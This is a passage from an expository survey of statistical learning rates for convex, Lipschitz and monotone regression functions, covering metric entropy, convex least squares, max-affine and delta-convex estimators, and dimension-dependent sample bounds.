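We now find the entropy of each class. For L-Lipschitz functions of one input, we cut [0, 1] into pieces of width ε/L and round the value of f at the centre of each piece to a multiple of ε. The resulting step function is within ε of f everywhere. From one piece to the next, the rounded value rises by ε, falls by ε or stays the same, so there are at most about 3^(L/ε) step functions for each starting value, and the entropy is of order L/ε. With d inputs there are of order (L/ε)^d cells, and V(ε) is of the same order. Putting v = d into the formula gives n^(−2/(d+2)), the same rate as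 the tents give.

For convex functions that are also Lipschitz, Bronshtein's theorem of 1976 gives an entropy of order ε^(−d/2). *Bracketing numbers of convex and m-monotone functions on polytopes* (2015) explains that Bronshtein derived it from a result about convex sets. The region above the graph of a convex function of d inputs is a convex set in d + 1 dimensions. For convex sets inside a ball of radius R in that space, the entropy is at most of order (R/ε)^(d/2). If two such regions are close, so are the functions, because the bound on steepness limits the vertical distance between nearby graphs.

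With v = d/2, the formula gives n^(−2/(d/2+2)), which is n^(−4/(d+4)). A convex Lipschitz function of ten inputs therefore has the same rate as a Lipschitz function of five. The same exponent holds on the cube for convex functions with bounded values and no limit on steepness, if the inputs are roughly uniform. But Kur and Putterman point out that the rate is slower on domains with curved edges.

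### Why convexity counts as two derivatives

The slope of an L-Lipschitz convex function of one variable never decreases and stays between −L and L, so its second derivative is nonnegative and integrates to at most 2L over the interval. This is a weaker condition than a bound on the second derivative at every point, because the slope can rise by the full 2L at a single kink, as it does for L|x − 1/2|.

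The limit on the total rise in slope is still enough, because a good approximation can use narrower pieces where the function bends more. Going from left to right, we start a new piece whenever the current one reaches width 1/m or the slope has risen by 2L/m since the piece began. Each can happen at most m times, so there are at most about 2m pieces. On a piece of width w over which the slope rises by s, the chord is off by at most ws/4, which here is at most L/(2m²). A sharp kink doesn't add to the error, because a piece ends there and the jump in slope falls between two pieces. For a function whose second derivative is at most 2L everywhere, m equal pieces give an error of at most L/(4m²), which is of the same order.

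Balázs proves a version of this for any number of inputs d. For every L-Lipschitz convex function on a ball of radius R, the maximum of some K tangent planes is within 36LR·K^(−2/d) of the function. Piecewise linear approximations with K pieces have errors of order K^(−1/d) for general Lipschitz functions. For d = 4 and K = 10,000, ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 for convex functions and 0.1 for general Lipschitz functions.

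The proof begins with a single tangent plane. If a plane touches f at z, its error at x is at most (g_x − g_z)·(x − z), where g_x and g_z are the gradients of f at the two points. It is therefore small if z is close to x and has a similar gradient. Finding points that are close in both respects looks like a problem in 2d dimensions, d for the position and d for the gradient. Convexity reduces it to d dimensions. For a convex function (g_x − g_z)·(x − z) is never negative, so if one moves every point x to x + t·g_x for some fixed t > 0, the squared distance between the images of x and z is at least

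‖x − z‖² + t²‖g_x − g_z‖².

If two images are within r of each other, then the original points are within r, their gradients are within r/t, and the tangent plane's error is at most r²/t. All the images lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius R + tL, and K points can be spread over it so that every image is within a distance of order K^(−1/d) of one of them. The error is therefore at most of order K^(−2/d). This result also gives Bronshtein's entropy up to a logarithmic factor, because an accuracy of ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) planes, each with d + 1 coefficients to round.

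A direct argument also shows that convex functions cannot be easier to learn than functions with two bounded derivatives. If the second derivative of f is never below −1 in any direction, then f(x) + ‖x‖²/2 is convex. A learner can add ‖X‖²/2 to every output, estimate the resulting convex function, and subtract ‖x‖²/2 from the estimate. Any method that learned convex functions faster than n^(−4/(d+4)) would therefore learn smooth functions faster than Stone's theorem allows. It also follows that knowing f is convex does not improve the exponent if f already has two bounded derivatives. Takatsu, Zhang and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *From Isotonic to Lipschitz Regression*, use decompositions of this kind to explain why shape constraints and smoothness conditions so often have the same rate.

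Guntuboyina and Sen show for one input that the class of smooth functions is equally rich around each of its members, while the class of convex functions is much sparser around some members than others. Relatively few convex functions lie close to a straight line, or to a convex function made of a few straight pieces, which is why an error close to 1/n is possible there. The n^(−4/5) rate is unavoidable around smoothly curved functions like x², which are the hardest convex functions to learn. If the learner knows in advance that f is within a certain multiple of n^(−2/5) of x² everywhere, answering x² without looking at the data has a squared error of order n^(−4/5), and Guntuboyina and Sen prove that no estimator can improve on this order. At a kink the estimate is probably worse than elsewhere, but only over a region too small to affect the average error.

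### Monotone functions and other shapes

Monotonicity is the other common shape constraint. A function of several inputs is monotone if it never decreases when an input increases. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example, in which the level of a leukaemia antigen rises with the white blood cell count and with a measure of the cells' DNA content.

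With one input, bounded monotone functions have a minimax rate of n^(−2/3), the same as Lipschitz functions. The reason is similar to the one for convex functions, with the slope in place of the second derivative. The slope of a non-decreasing function is never negative, and its integral is at most the function's total rise. Takatsu and colleagues use the fact that every L-Lipschitz function f of one input is a non-decreasing function minus Lx. A method for monotone functions can therefore learn f if we add LX to each output before fitting and subtract Lx from the fitted function.

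The same argument works with d inputs. If f is L-Lipschitz, then f(x) + L(x₁ + … + x_d) is monotone, so monotone functions cannot be learned at a better rate than n^(−2/(d+2)). The new function is also Lipschitz, with a constant of at most L(1 + √d), so assuming monotonicity in addition to a Lipschitz bound never improves the exponent.

Without a Lipschitz bound, monotone functions of three or more inputs are harder to learn than Lipschitz functions, because they can have tall bumps in some of the cells. Suppose the cells are numbered along each axis, and take the diagonal layer of cells whose d numbers add up to a fixed total near the middle of the range. Let f be 0 in all cells with a smaller total and 1 in all cells with a larger one. For any two cells in the layer, each has a larger number than the other along some axis, so f can take any value between 0 and 1 on each cell and still be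 monotone. This allows of order m^(d−1) bumps of height 1. With h = σ = 1, the condition n·m^(−d)·h² ≤ σ² holds when m^d = n, which means about one sample per cell. The layer takes up a fraction of about 1/m of the cube, so the error is of order n^(−1/d).

For example, with three inputs and a million samples, there are 100 cells along each axis and 7,500 cells in the layer, or 0.75 per cent of the cube. The learner has about one noisy observation for each cell in the layer, and the values in these cells are unrelated to each other.

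Han and colleagues prove that the minimax rate for monotone functions is n^(−min{2/(d+2), 1/d}), up to logarithmic factors. The two exponents are equal at d = 2, and for d ≥ 3 the layer gives the slower rate, n^(−1/d). Entropy leads to the same rate. Han and colleagues cite a theorem that the entropy of bounded monotone functions is of order ε^(−2(d−1)) for d ≥ 3, and the balance formula with v = 2(d − 1) then gives n^(−1/d). With three inputs, the rate is n^(−1/3) for monotone functions, n^(−2/5) for Lipschitz functions and n^(−4/7) for convex Lipschitz functions.

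Guntuboyina and Sen list further constraints in their 2017 review. A unimodal function of one input decreases and then increases. It consists of two monotone parts and a turning point, so its entropy is of the same order as for monotone functions and the exponent does not change. A k-monotone function has a monotone (k−1)th derivative, so monotone functions are the case k = 1 and convex functions the case k = 2. Each increase in k allows only smaller bumps, of height m^(−k), and the lower bound for k = 3 is n^(−6/7). Constraints on higher derivatives therefore improve the exponent, but theories of the subject matter seldom imply them.

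Other assumptions improve the exponent by reducing the effective number of inputs. In an additive model, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). The entropy is about d times that of a one-input class, so the exponent is the same as for one input. Han and colleagues report n^(−2/3) for sums of bounded monotone functions, with a constant that depends on d. In a single index model, f(x) = g(β·x) for an unknown function g of one variable and an unknown direction β. Since β is only a list of d numbers, it adds very little entropy. These are much stronger assumptions than monotonicity or convexity. Han and colleagues note that several genetics studies have found additive models inadequate, although it is widely accepted that genetic effects on traits such as height are monotone.

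### How many samples the rates imply

The table shows how many samples would bring the squared error down to 0.01 if L, σ and all the hidden constants were 1. Lipschitz functions would need 10^(d+2) samples, convex Lipschitz functions 10^((d+4)/2), and monotone functions 100^d for d ≥ 2. The column for linear functions uses the usual error of σ²(d + 1)/n for d + 1 coefficients. The entropy of linear functions grows only like the logarithm of 1/ε, and Balázs uses this to show that their best possible rate is 1/n.

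| Number of inputs d | Linear | Convex and Lipschitz | Lipschitz | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | about 316 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 10^7 | 10^12 | 10^20 |
| 20 | 2,100 | 10^12 | 10^22 | 10^40 |

With one or two inputs, convexity reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of three to ten. With ten inputs, convex functions need ten million samples and Lipschitz functions need a trillion. With twenty, even convex functions need too many samples for most purposes. For large d, the number in the convex column is roughly the square root of the number in the Lipschitz column.

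Convexity also makes the result less sensitive to L. To reach a squared error E, the formulas above require

n = σ²·L^d·E^(−(d+2)/2) for Lipschitz functions, and

n = σ²·L^(d/2)·E^(−(d+4)/4) for convex Lipschitz functions.

With ten inputs, doubling L multiplies the number of samples needed by 1,024 for Lipschitz functions and by 32 for convex ones. A limit of L = 1 is strict when there are many inputs, because a function that can change at a rate of up to 1 in each input separately can have L as large as √d. For d = 10, L = √d would raise the table's entries by a factor of 100,000 for Lipschitz functions and about 316 for convex ones. The error rates depend on σ² and n only through σ²/n, so four times the noise variance requires four times the samples in both cases.

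The table is a poor guide to the actual errors when d is large, because the hidden constants depend on d. In the lower-bound construction for convex functions, the gaps between neighbouring cells are ½√(d−1) times as wide as the cells. With ten inputs, the gap is one and a half times the width of a cell, and the cells take up only about 0.01 per cent of the cube. The construction gives the right exponent, but its lower bound on the error is far smaller than n^(−4/(d+4)).

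For Lipschitz functions, the formula can overestimate the number of samples needed. If the inputs are uniform on the cube, the Poincaré inequality implies that the variance of f(X) is at most L²/π² for every d, which is about 0.10 when L = 1. With σ = 1, a learner that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average of 100 outputs therefore has a squared error of at most about 0.11. For d = 20, the formula with constants set to 1 gives about 30 billion samples for the same error.

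## What fitting methods achieve

The list of candidate functions behind the upper bounds is far too long to search, so people who want a convex estimate usually fit one by least squares. This method reaches the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, with up to four input variables but not with five or more.

### Convex least squares

Let θ_i be the fitted value at the sample point X_i, and let g_i be the slope vector of a plane that touches the estimate there. Convex least squares solves a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

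minimise Σ_i (Y_i − θ_i)²

subject to θ_i ≥ θ_j + g_j·(X_i − X_j) for every pair i ≠ j.

The right-hand side is the height of X_j's plane at X_i, so no plane can lie above the fitted value at any data point. The estimate at a new point x is the height of the highest plane there, max_j (θ_j + g_j·(x − X_j)).

For n samples of d inputs, the programme has n(d + 1) unknowns and n(n − 1) inequalities. With 10,000 samples of ten inputs, that makes 110,000 unknowns and about 100 million inequalities. With one input, Guntuboyina and Sen note that n − 2 inequalities are enough, because the only requirement is that the slope does not decrease from one pair of neighbouring sample points to the next.

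The programme has no tuning parameter, whereas nearest neighbours requires a choice of k. The convexity constraint smooths the fit. If the outputs at 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0, 1 and 0, the closest convex fit is constant at 1/3, because a convex function cannot have a peak in the middle. If the outputs are 0, −1 and 0, a convex function can pass through all three points, so least squares reproduces them exactly, including any noise.

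The fitted values at the sample points are unique, but the estimate elsewhere is not, and it can be very large near the edge of the domain. Balázs, György and Szepesvári (2015), in *Near-optimal max-affine estimators for convex regression*, give an example in which f is 0 everywhere on [0, 1] and each output is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the two leftmost sample points are 0.49 and 0.51, with outputs 1 and −1, and all the other outputs are −1. A convex function can fit these data exactly, so the least-squares estimate does. To the left of 0.49, the estimate must lie on or above the line through the two leftmost points, which reaches 40 at x = 0.1. The line is steeper if the two points are closer together. Such samples are very rare, but the resulting errors are so large that the expected squared error is infinite for every n ≥ 2.

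Balázs and colleagues avoid this by requiring the estimate's values to lie between −B and B and its slopes to be at most L in size. The problem is still a quadratic programme, but the user must supply B and L. Another way to analyse the method is to measure the error only at the sample points, which involves no extrapolation.

### Four inputs and five

Kur and colleagues take this second approach, and theirs are the first convergence rates for the unrestricted programme with two or more inputs. They assume normal noise and sample points on a regular grid in a polytope, which is a region with flat faces, like the cube. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case squared error is of order

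n^(−4/(d+4)) for d ≤ 4, and

n^(−2/d) for d ≥ 5.

The minimax rate is n^(−4/(d+4)) for every number of inputs d, and least squares achieves it only up to four inputs. Kur and colleagues also construct functions on which least squares has the larger error beyond four inputs, so its slower rate there is not an artefact of a loose proof.

Supplying B or L does not help. With random samples, uniform on a polytope, the lower bound of n^(−2/d) also applies to least squares over convex functions with values between −B and B. Over convex functions with steepness at most L, it applies on every convex domain. (On a ball, the version that uses only B is optimal.)

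The table gives the number of samples that would reduce the squared error to 0.01, with all constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors ignored.

| Number of inputs d | Best method, convex and Lipschitz | Convex least squares | Best method, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^4 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| 5 | about 32,000 | 10^5 | 10^7 |
| 10 | 10^7 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| 20 | 10^12 | 10^20 | 10^22 |

With d ≥ 5 inputs, convex least squares converges at the best possible rate for Lipschitz functions of d − 2 inputs. Convexity then reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 100 in this table, but with ten inputs a better method could use it to reduce the number by a factor of 100,000.

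### How least squares fits the noise

Write ξ_i for the noise Y_i − f(X_i). The average squared error of a candidate function g on the sample is

(1/n) Σ ξ_i² − (2/n) Σ ξ_i (g − f)(X_i) + (1/n) Σ (g − f)(X_i)².

The first term is the same for every g. We call (1/n) Σ ξ_i (g − f)(X_i) the overlap of g with the noise. Least squares chooses the g that maximizes this overlap minus half the squared distance from g to f. If functions some distance from f have a large overlap, the fit moves away from f towards them.

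The bumps that prove the minimax lower bound also show how large the overlap can be. Take L = σ = 1 and ignore constants. A curved convex function has room for bumps of height m^(−2) on cells with sides of length 1/m. Each cell contains about n·m^(−d) samples, and their noise adds up to about √(n·m^(−d)), with a random sign. The fit can include the bump where the sum is positive and leave it out where the sum is negative. Over all m^d cells, the overlap is then about

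(1/n)·m^d·m^(−2)·√(n·m^(−d)) = m^((d−4)/2)/√n.

With up to three inputs, this shrinks as m grows, so narrow bumps hardly matter. With four inputs, bumps of every width contribute equally, which adds a logarithmic factor. With five or more inputs, the narrowest bumps contribute most. They can be as narrow as the spacing between the sample points, so m = n^(1/d) and the overlap is about n^(−2/d).

Adding up the overlaps for m = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives, up to a constant, the entropy integral ∫√V(ε) dε divided by √n. The metric entropy V(ε) is of order ε^(−d/2) for convex functions, so the integral down to ε = 0 is finite only for d < 4. When d ≥ 5, the proofs of Kur and colleagues and of Balázs and colleagues cut it off at about ε = n^(−2/d). A fit at squared distance t² from f incurs a penalty of t²/2, which the overlap must offset. The overlap is at most of order n^(−2/d), so t² is too,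 which gives the upper bound on the error.

Kur and colleagues prove the lower bound for a convex function made of about √n affine pieces that together approximate ‖x‖². Their proof does not cover f(x) = ‖x‖² itself. For that f, the fit can be f plus bumps of height n^(−2/d), which increase the squared error by only about n^(−4/d). They leave open whether the error for this f is of order n^(−2/d) or smaller.

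Where f is affine, it has no curvature, so adding such bumps would make it non-convex. To overlap much with the noise, the fit has to move from f to a curved function, such as ‖x‖² with bumps. If f has k pieces, it is within about k^(−2/d) of ‖x‖², so the move adds a penalty of about k^(−4/d) to the squared error. When k = √n, this penalty is about n^(−2/d), the same order as the gain from the overlap. Least squares therefore moves a squared distance of this order away from the truth to fit the noise more closely.

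Least squares can be optimal even when the entropy integral is infinite. Kur and colleagues point out that it reaches the minimax rate for monotone functions of any number of inputs. Monotone functions are hard to learn because of a thin layer of cells, whereas convex functions on a polytope are hard to learn because small changes can be made to a smooth function everywhere at once.

### Functions with few affine pieces

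When f has fewer than √n affine pieces, ‖x‖² is too far away for the whole move to pay. The fit can still go part of the way, because any weighted average of two convex functions is convex. Going a fraction s of the way gains an overlap of about s·n^(−2/d) and costs about s²·k^(−4/d)/2. The best choice is s = k^(4/d)·n^(−2/d), and the squared distance from f is then

s²·k^(−4/d) = (k/n)^(4/d).

Kur and colleagues prove that this order is correct for d ≥ 5, up to logarithmic factors, with matching lower bounds for k up to about √n. For d ≤ 4 the error is of order k/n, the same as for fitting a formula with about k unknown coefficients. The pieces must have few faces because the power of log n in the upper bound grows with the number of faces.

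Suppose there are ten inputs and a million samples, and ignore constant factors. If f has 1,000 affine pieces, convex least squares has a squared error of about 0.063, while the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve is about 0.019. If f is a single affine function, the error of convex least squares falls to about 0.004. Ordinary linear regression, which has only 11 coefficients to estimate, would have an error of 0.000011. In ten dimensions, convex least squares is more accurate when f is simple, but much less accurate than a method designed for simple functions.

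With one input, least squares gets almost all of this benefit. Guntuboyina and Sen show that, for any convex function α made of k affine pieces, the error of least squares is at most the mean squared distance between f and α plus σ²k^(5/4)/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every α at once, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of pieces. Other methods with this property fit a separate estimate for each k and then select or combine them, which takes more computation and an estimate of the noise variance.

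When f is not convex, Guntuboyina and Sen prove the same bounds on the distance from the estimate to the convex function closest to f. More data bring the estimate closer to this convex function, but the gap between that function and f remains.

### Limiting the number of planes

Least squares fails with many inputs because it can use as many planes as there are samples, and so fit bumps as narrow as the spacing between sample points. Balázs and colleagues allow only K planes. The best maximum of K planes is within order K^(−2/d) of any convex Lipschitz function, which adds K^(−4/d) to the squared error. Estimating K(d + 1) coefficients from n samples adds about dK/n, apart from a logarithm. Ignoring the factor d, the two are equal when

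K = n^(d/(d+4)),

and both are then of order n^(−4/(d+4)), the minimax rate. With ten inputs and a million samples, K is about 19,300, so each plane has about 52 samples on average to determine its 11 coefficients. Balázs and colleagues prove that the estimate with the smallest sum of squared errors among maxima of K planes reaches this rate for every d, up to logarithmic factors.

That estimate is hard to find. Once each sample is assigned to a plane, the best coefficients are again the solution of a quadratic programme, with about nK inequalities. But the theorem concerns the best grouping, which Balázs and colleagues consider too difficult to search for. Instead, they draw K sample points at random as centres, assign each sample to the nearest centre, and solve the programme for this grouping. Their theorem does not cover the random grouping, which may not be the best one. For example,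 if the true function is nearly affine over long, thin regions, groups of neighbouring points would not match those regions.

### An efficient estimator with the optimal rate

Kur and Putterman's estimator avoids choosing the grouping. It is for five or more inputs and works with simplices, which are the regions spanned by d + 1 corner points in d dimensions, such as triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.

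For every convex L-Lipschitz function f, there is a convex function that is affine on each of K simplices and has a squared distance from f of order K^(−4/d), outside a small region near the edge of the domain. The proof constructs this function by drawing random points from the region above the graph of f and taking the lower surface of their convex hull, which is convex and consists of simplices.

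The learner doesn't know f, so it doesn't know these simplices. But it knows the distribution of the inputs and can draw n extra input points from it. With high probability, each of the K unknown simplices can be mostly filled with a few simplices whose corners are extra points. So the algorithm, which has four steps, can treat every simplex with corners among these points as a candidate.

1. On each candidate simplex, use half of the data to fit an affine function.
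2. Use the other half to estimate how far this affine function is from f on the simplex.
3. Find a convex L-Lipschitz function that is within the estimated distance of the affine fit on every candidate simplex at once.
4. Limit the values of this function, and convert the result back into a convex function.

With high probability, the true function f satisfies all the conditions in the third step, so a solution exists. On a simplex where f is nearly affine, the estimated distance is small, so f and the solution are both close to the same affine function and therefore to each other. Such simplices cover almost the whole domain, and the algorithm does not need to identify them.

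The total error is a sum over the simplices. If a simplex contains a fraction p of the inputs, its affine fit uses about pn samples and has a squared error of about d/(pn). Weighted by p, this adds about d/n to the total, whatever the size of the simplex. About K simplices therefore contribute dK/n, and setting K = n^(d/(d+4)) again gives the minimax rate.

The second step is difficult because the obvious estimate of the distance, the average squared residual minus the noise variance, is too noisy. With 100 samples in a simplex, its random variation is of order 0.1, while the quantity being estimated can be of order 0.01. Kur and Putterman use the fact that f minus an affine function is still convex to estimate the size of this difference much more accurately.

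The running time of n^(O(d)) quickly becomes impractical. With five inputs and 100 extra points, there are about 1.2 billion candidate simplices, and the programme in the third step has on the order of n^(2d+2), or 10^24, variables and constraints. The error guarantee also includes a power of log n that can be as high as 3d. With five inputs and all constants set to 1, n^(−4/9)·(log n)^15 falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10^75. Kur and Putterman conjecture that the logarithmic factors are unnecessary and present the result as a proof of concept.

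Their method requires random sampling, whereas most estimators for shape constraints work equally well when the sample points form a regular grid.

### Dropping constraints

Another line of work keeps least squares but reduces the computation it needs. *Convex Regression at Scale* (Senapati and Blanchet, 2026) keeps only those of the n² inequalities that require each sample point's plane to lie at or below the fitted values at the K nearest sample points. It also imposes the bounds B and L and adds a small penalty on the slopes. The estimate is still convex because it is the maximum of n planes, but a plane can now rise above the fitted value at a distant sample point, which makes the estimate there higher than the fitted value.

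They prove that such violations are small if K is large enough. A chain of neighbouring sample points leads from X_j to a distant point X_i. If the chain were straight, the inequalities between neighbours would make the slope along it non-decreasing, and the missing inequality between X_j and X_i would follow exactly. Real chains bend slightly, so the missing inequality holds only approximately.

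The argument is different if f is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A tangent plane to f at one point is then well below f at any distant point. Since the full estimate is close to f, its inequalities between distant points hold by a clear margin. With high probability, the reduced programme, which omits these inequalities, therefore has exactly the same solution as the full one.

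For more than four inputs, the theorems require K of order n^(2(d−1)/(2d−1)) in general, and n^((d+1)/(d+2)) if f is strongly convex. With ten inputs and a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, K is about 480,000 and 320,000 respectively, so roughly half or a third of the inequalities remain. The reduction is much larger with few inputs: for two, K is of order n^(5/9), or about 2,150 neighbours per point instead of a million. Smaller neighbourhoods than the theorems require may also be sufficient, and did well in the experiments of Senapati and Blanchet.

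The reduced programme has the same upper bound on error as the full one, up to logarithmic factors. This bound matches the optimal rate with two or three inputs, but with d ≥ 5 inputs it is n^(−2/d), which is slower than optimal. Dropping constraints therefore saves computing time without removing the statistical weakness of least squares. Senapati and Blanchet leave lower bounds for their estimator to future work, so dropping constraints may increase or decrease the error on some functions.

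### Lipschitz functions without a known constant

Least squares is less attractive for functions that are only Lipschitz. These functions can have bumps of height 1/m instead of m^(−2), so the overlap with the noise is about m^((d−2)/2)/√n, and narrow bumps dominate when there are three or more inputs. The same reasoning as before guarantees only an error of order n^(−1/d), compared with a minimax rate of n^(−2/(d+2)).

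Nearest neighbours reach the minimax rate by simple averaging. If the inputs are spread fairly evenly, the k sample points closest to x are within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), so the values of f there differ from f(x) by at most about L(k/n)^(1/d). Averaging k outputs reduces the noise variance to σ²/k. The squared error is therefore about

L²(k/n)^(2/d) + σ²/k.

With L = σ = 1, the two terms are equal at k = n^(2/(d+2)), where each equals n^(−2/(d+2)). With ten input variables and a million samples, k is 10. The ten nearest points are then about 0.3 of the cube's side length away, and the squared error is about 0.2.

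The best k depends on L and σ, which the learner usually doesn't know. The standard solution is cross-validation, which tries several values of k and compares their errors on data held out from the fit. The nearest-neighbour estimate also jumps wherever the set of nearest neighbours changes, so it is not itself Lipschitz.

In *Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions*, Balázs extends max-affine fitting to give a continuous estimate that needs neither L nor cross-validation. Each piece has a centre c_k and consists of an affine function plus a multiple of the distance from the centre:

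f̂(x) = max_k [b_k + u_k·(x − c_k) + v_k‖x − c_k‖].

If v_k is negative, the piece can be a cone that points upwards, and the maximum of several such cones need not be convex. The maximum is always delta-convex, meaning it is the difference of two convex functions.

The maximum of a set of cones can approximate any L-Lipschitz function f. Each cone has its tip at height f(c_k) over a centre c_k and falls with slope L in every direction. Since f cannot fall faster than this, every cone lies on or below f. If each x is within ε of some centre, the cone over that centre has fallen by at most Lε at x, and f(x) is at most Lε above the tip, so the maximum of the cones is within 2Lε of f. More centres improve the accuracy without making the cones steeper. Balázs could not prove the same for some other piecewise affine families.

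The algorithm first chooses centres from the sample points, repeatedly adding the point farthest from all the existing centres. It stops when the number of centres K reaches about n(ε/R)², where ε is the largest remaining distance to a centre and R is the radius of the data. At that point the squared approximation error, of order ε², is about equal to the estimation error, of order K/n. If the inputs have d coordinates but lie on a surface of lower dimension d*, the distances shrink faster as centres are added, and the algorithm stops earlier, at about n^(d*/(d*+2)) centres. For a million samples that is 100,000 centres if d* = 10, but only 1,000 if d* = 2.

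The next step is a convex programme that minimises the total squared error, using for each sample the piece whose centre is nearest. At each centre, inequalities keep the other pieces at or below the piece belonging to that centre. This takes K² inequalities instead of n², so with 1,000 centres and a million samples there are a million inequalities instead of a trillion.

Because L is unknown, the programme adds a penalty of order z²·dK/n, where z is the largest slope in the estimate. For a fit with slopes near the true L, the penalty is about L²dK/n, the same order as the estimation error, so it does not worsen the rate. For much steeper fits, the penalty would outweigh any improvement from following the noise, so the slopes of the estimate exceed L by at most logarithmic factors. A final local search can improve the fit, but the theorem does not require it.

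The squared error of the delta-convex estimate is of order n^(−2/(d*+2)), up to logarithmic factors, with a probability the user can set. This is the minimax rate for data of dimension d*, and the running time is polynomial in n and d. The logarithmic factors can be as large as (ln n)^8, which is more than a billion for a million samples, so the theorem establishes the exponent but is no use for estimating the actual error. Nearest neighbours, kernel averages and some tree-based methods also reach this rate, and some of the trees do so without held-out data. The delta-convex estimate has the advantage of also being continuous, with controlled slopes.

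Setting all v_k to 0 makes the estimate a maximum of planes, and the same programme then fits convex functions. The theorem for this version holds for random samples of two or more points, and neither L nor a bound on f needs to be known. Its error bound may not reach the optimal rate for convex functions.

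## How the sample grows with the number of inputs

The rates in the last two sections hold for a fixed number of inputs d, and their hidden constants depend on d. The rates alone therefore do not determine how many samples are needed to reach a given error with a hundred inputs, or how many more are needed with two hundred.

Kunsch (2018), in *The Difficulty of Monte Carlo Approximation of Multivariate Monotone Functions*, shows that for monotone functions of d inputs with values between −1 and 1, the best possible average absolute error from n noise-free values lies between n^(−1/d)/(6d) and d·n^(−1/d). These bounds differ by a factor of only 6d², but the corresponding bounds on the number of values needed for an error of ε, (1/(6dε))^d and (d/ε)^d, differ by a factor of (6d²)^d. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is less than 1 and the upper bound is 10^20.

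### Fixed sample points

In 1957 Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality", which now usually means that the cost of a given accuracy grows exponentially with d. Hinrichs, Novak and Woźniakowski (2010), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Monotone and Convex Functions of Many Variables*, proved that convex functions suffer from it when the method of choosing sample points involves no randomness. Their functions are convex on the unit cube with values between 0 and 1, and the observations contain no noise. The task is only to estimate the integral of f, which is its average over the cube. The method may choose each point in the light of the earlier values. To get the error below a certain constant, it still needs at least

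(11/10)^d / (2(d + 1))

values. This is only 68 for d = 100, but about 470,000 for d = 200 and 5 × 10^17 for d = 500.

To prove this, we run the method on the function that is 0 everywhere and note the points it chooses. Let f⁺ be the largest convex function that is 0 at all these points and at most 1 on the cube. The method gives the same answer for f⁺ as for 0, so its error on one of them is at least half the integral of f⁺. f⁺ is 0 on the convex hull of the sample points, the smallest convex set that contains them. We still have to show that the hull fills very little of the cube.

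Every sample point lies in the hull of at most d + 1 corners of the cube, so the hull of n points lies inside the hull of at most n(d + 1) corners. For each of these corners v, consider the ball whose diameter is the segment from the cube's centre c to v. These balls cover the hull of the corners. If a point x of that hull were outside all of them, the angle at x between the directions to c and to v would be less than 90 degrees for every v. All these corners would then be on one side of a plane through x, and x could not be a weighted average of them.

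Each ball has a squared radius of d/16, or about 0.063d. The squared distance from its centre to a random point of the cube averages about 0.146d, so a random point is very unlikely to be in the ball. Hinrichs and colleagues show that each ball covers at most a fraction (10/11)^d of the cube. They also show that this estimate still holds if the hull is slightly enlarged, and that f⁺ is at least a positive constant outside the enlarged hull. The integral of f⁺ therefore stays above a positive constant unless n is exponentially large in d.

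Random sampling avoids the problem. The average of f at n random points has a root mean squared error of at most 1/√n for every d, so with 10,000 points this error is at most 0.01. For any fixed set of points, some convex function has a misleading average, but its average over most other sets would not be misleading. For example, f⁺ is positive on nearly the whole cube, so a fresh random sample would show that it is not 0.

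Estimating the whole function is at least as hard as estimating its integral, because one can integrate the estimate. The lower bound for fixed points therefore also applies to estimating the whole function. Hinrichs and colleagues left open whether random points remove the exponential growth in this problem.

For monotone functions of d inputs, Kunsch found that choosing points at random reduces the number of function values needed, but that this number still grows faster than any power of d. Any deterministic method needs at least 2^(d−1) values for an average absolute error of 1/2 or less. With random points, the number needed for an error of ε is of order exp(√d/ε), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent, as long as ε is not much below 1/√d. For d = 100 and ε = 0.5, this is about 5 × 10^8 instead of 6 × 10^29. At ε = 1/√d, the exponent √d/ε equals d, so the growth is exponential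 again.

### Random samples and a bound on steepness

With a Lipschitz bound, the sample size can grow polynomially with the dimension d when the Lipschitz constant L and the error tolerance ε are fixed. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues consider noise-free samples of an L-Lipschitz function f at inputs from the d-dimensional standard normal distribution. Their learner is agnostic, so f need not be convex. With d^(O(L²/ε²)) samples, it returns a convex L-Lipschitz function whose root error is at most ε more than that of the best such function.

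The learner first fits a polynomial. The Hermite polynomials of one variable begin 1, x, (x² − 1)/√2, and products of them give polynomials in d variables. Under the normal distribution, the product of two different ones averages zero and the square of each averages 1. Any function with a finite mean square is a sum of multiples of them, and the coefficient of the polynomial h is the average of f(X)h(X). Rapid variation in f requires terms of high degree, and the exact relation is

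E‖∇f(X)‖² = sum over all h of (degree of h) × (coefficient of h)².

If f is L-Lipschitz, the left side is at most L², so the squared coefficients of all terms with degree above D add up to at most L²/D. If D = L²/ε², dropping these terms leaves a squared error of at most ε².

The number of remaining coefficients grows like d^D when D is fixed, and the learner estimates each one by averaging f(X)h(X) over the samples. Noise in the outputs would make little difference, because noise with variance σ² adds only σ² to the variance of each term in the average.

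With 100 inputs, L = 1 and all constants ignored, the bound is 10^8 samples at ε = 0.5 and 10^200 at ε = 0.1, which no one could collect. These figures only illustrate how the bound grows. The proof needs far more samples, because it uses polynomials of degree 64L²/ε² and the exponent in its sample bound is about twice that degree. At ε = 0.5, this gives more than 10^1000 samples.

The polynomial predicts any L-Lipschitz function to within ε, convex or not, and knowing that f is convex does not reduce the required sample size. But when the number of inputs d is fixed and large, convexity doubles the exponent in the error rate.

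### Turning the polynomial into a convex function

The second step replaces the polynomial with a convex function close to it. The learner lays a fine grid over a box that contains nearly all of the normal distribution and evaluates the polynomial at every grid point. It then fits a maximum of planes to these values by solving a least squares programme like the one for convex regression, weighting each grid point by the probability of its cell and limiting every slope to L.

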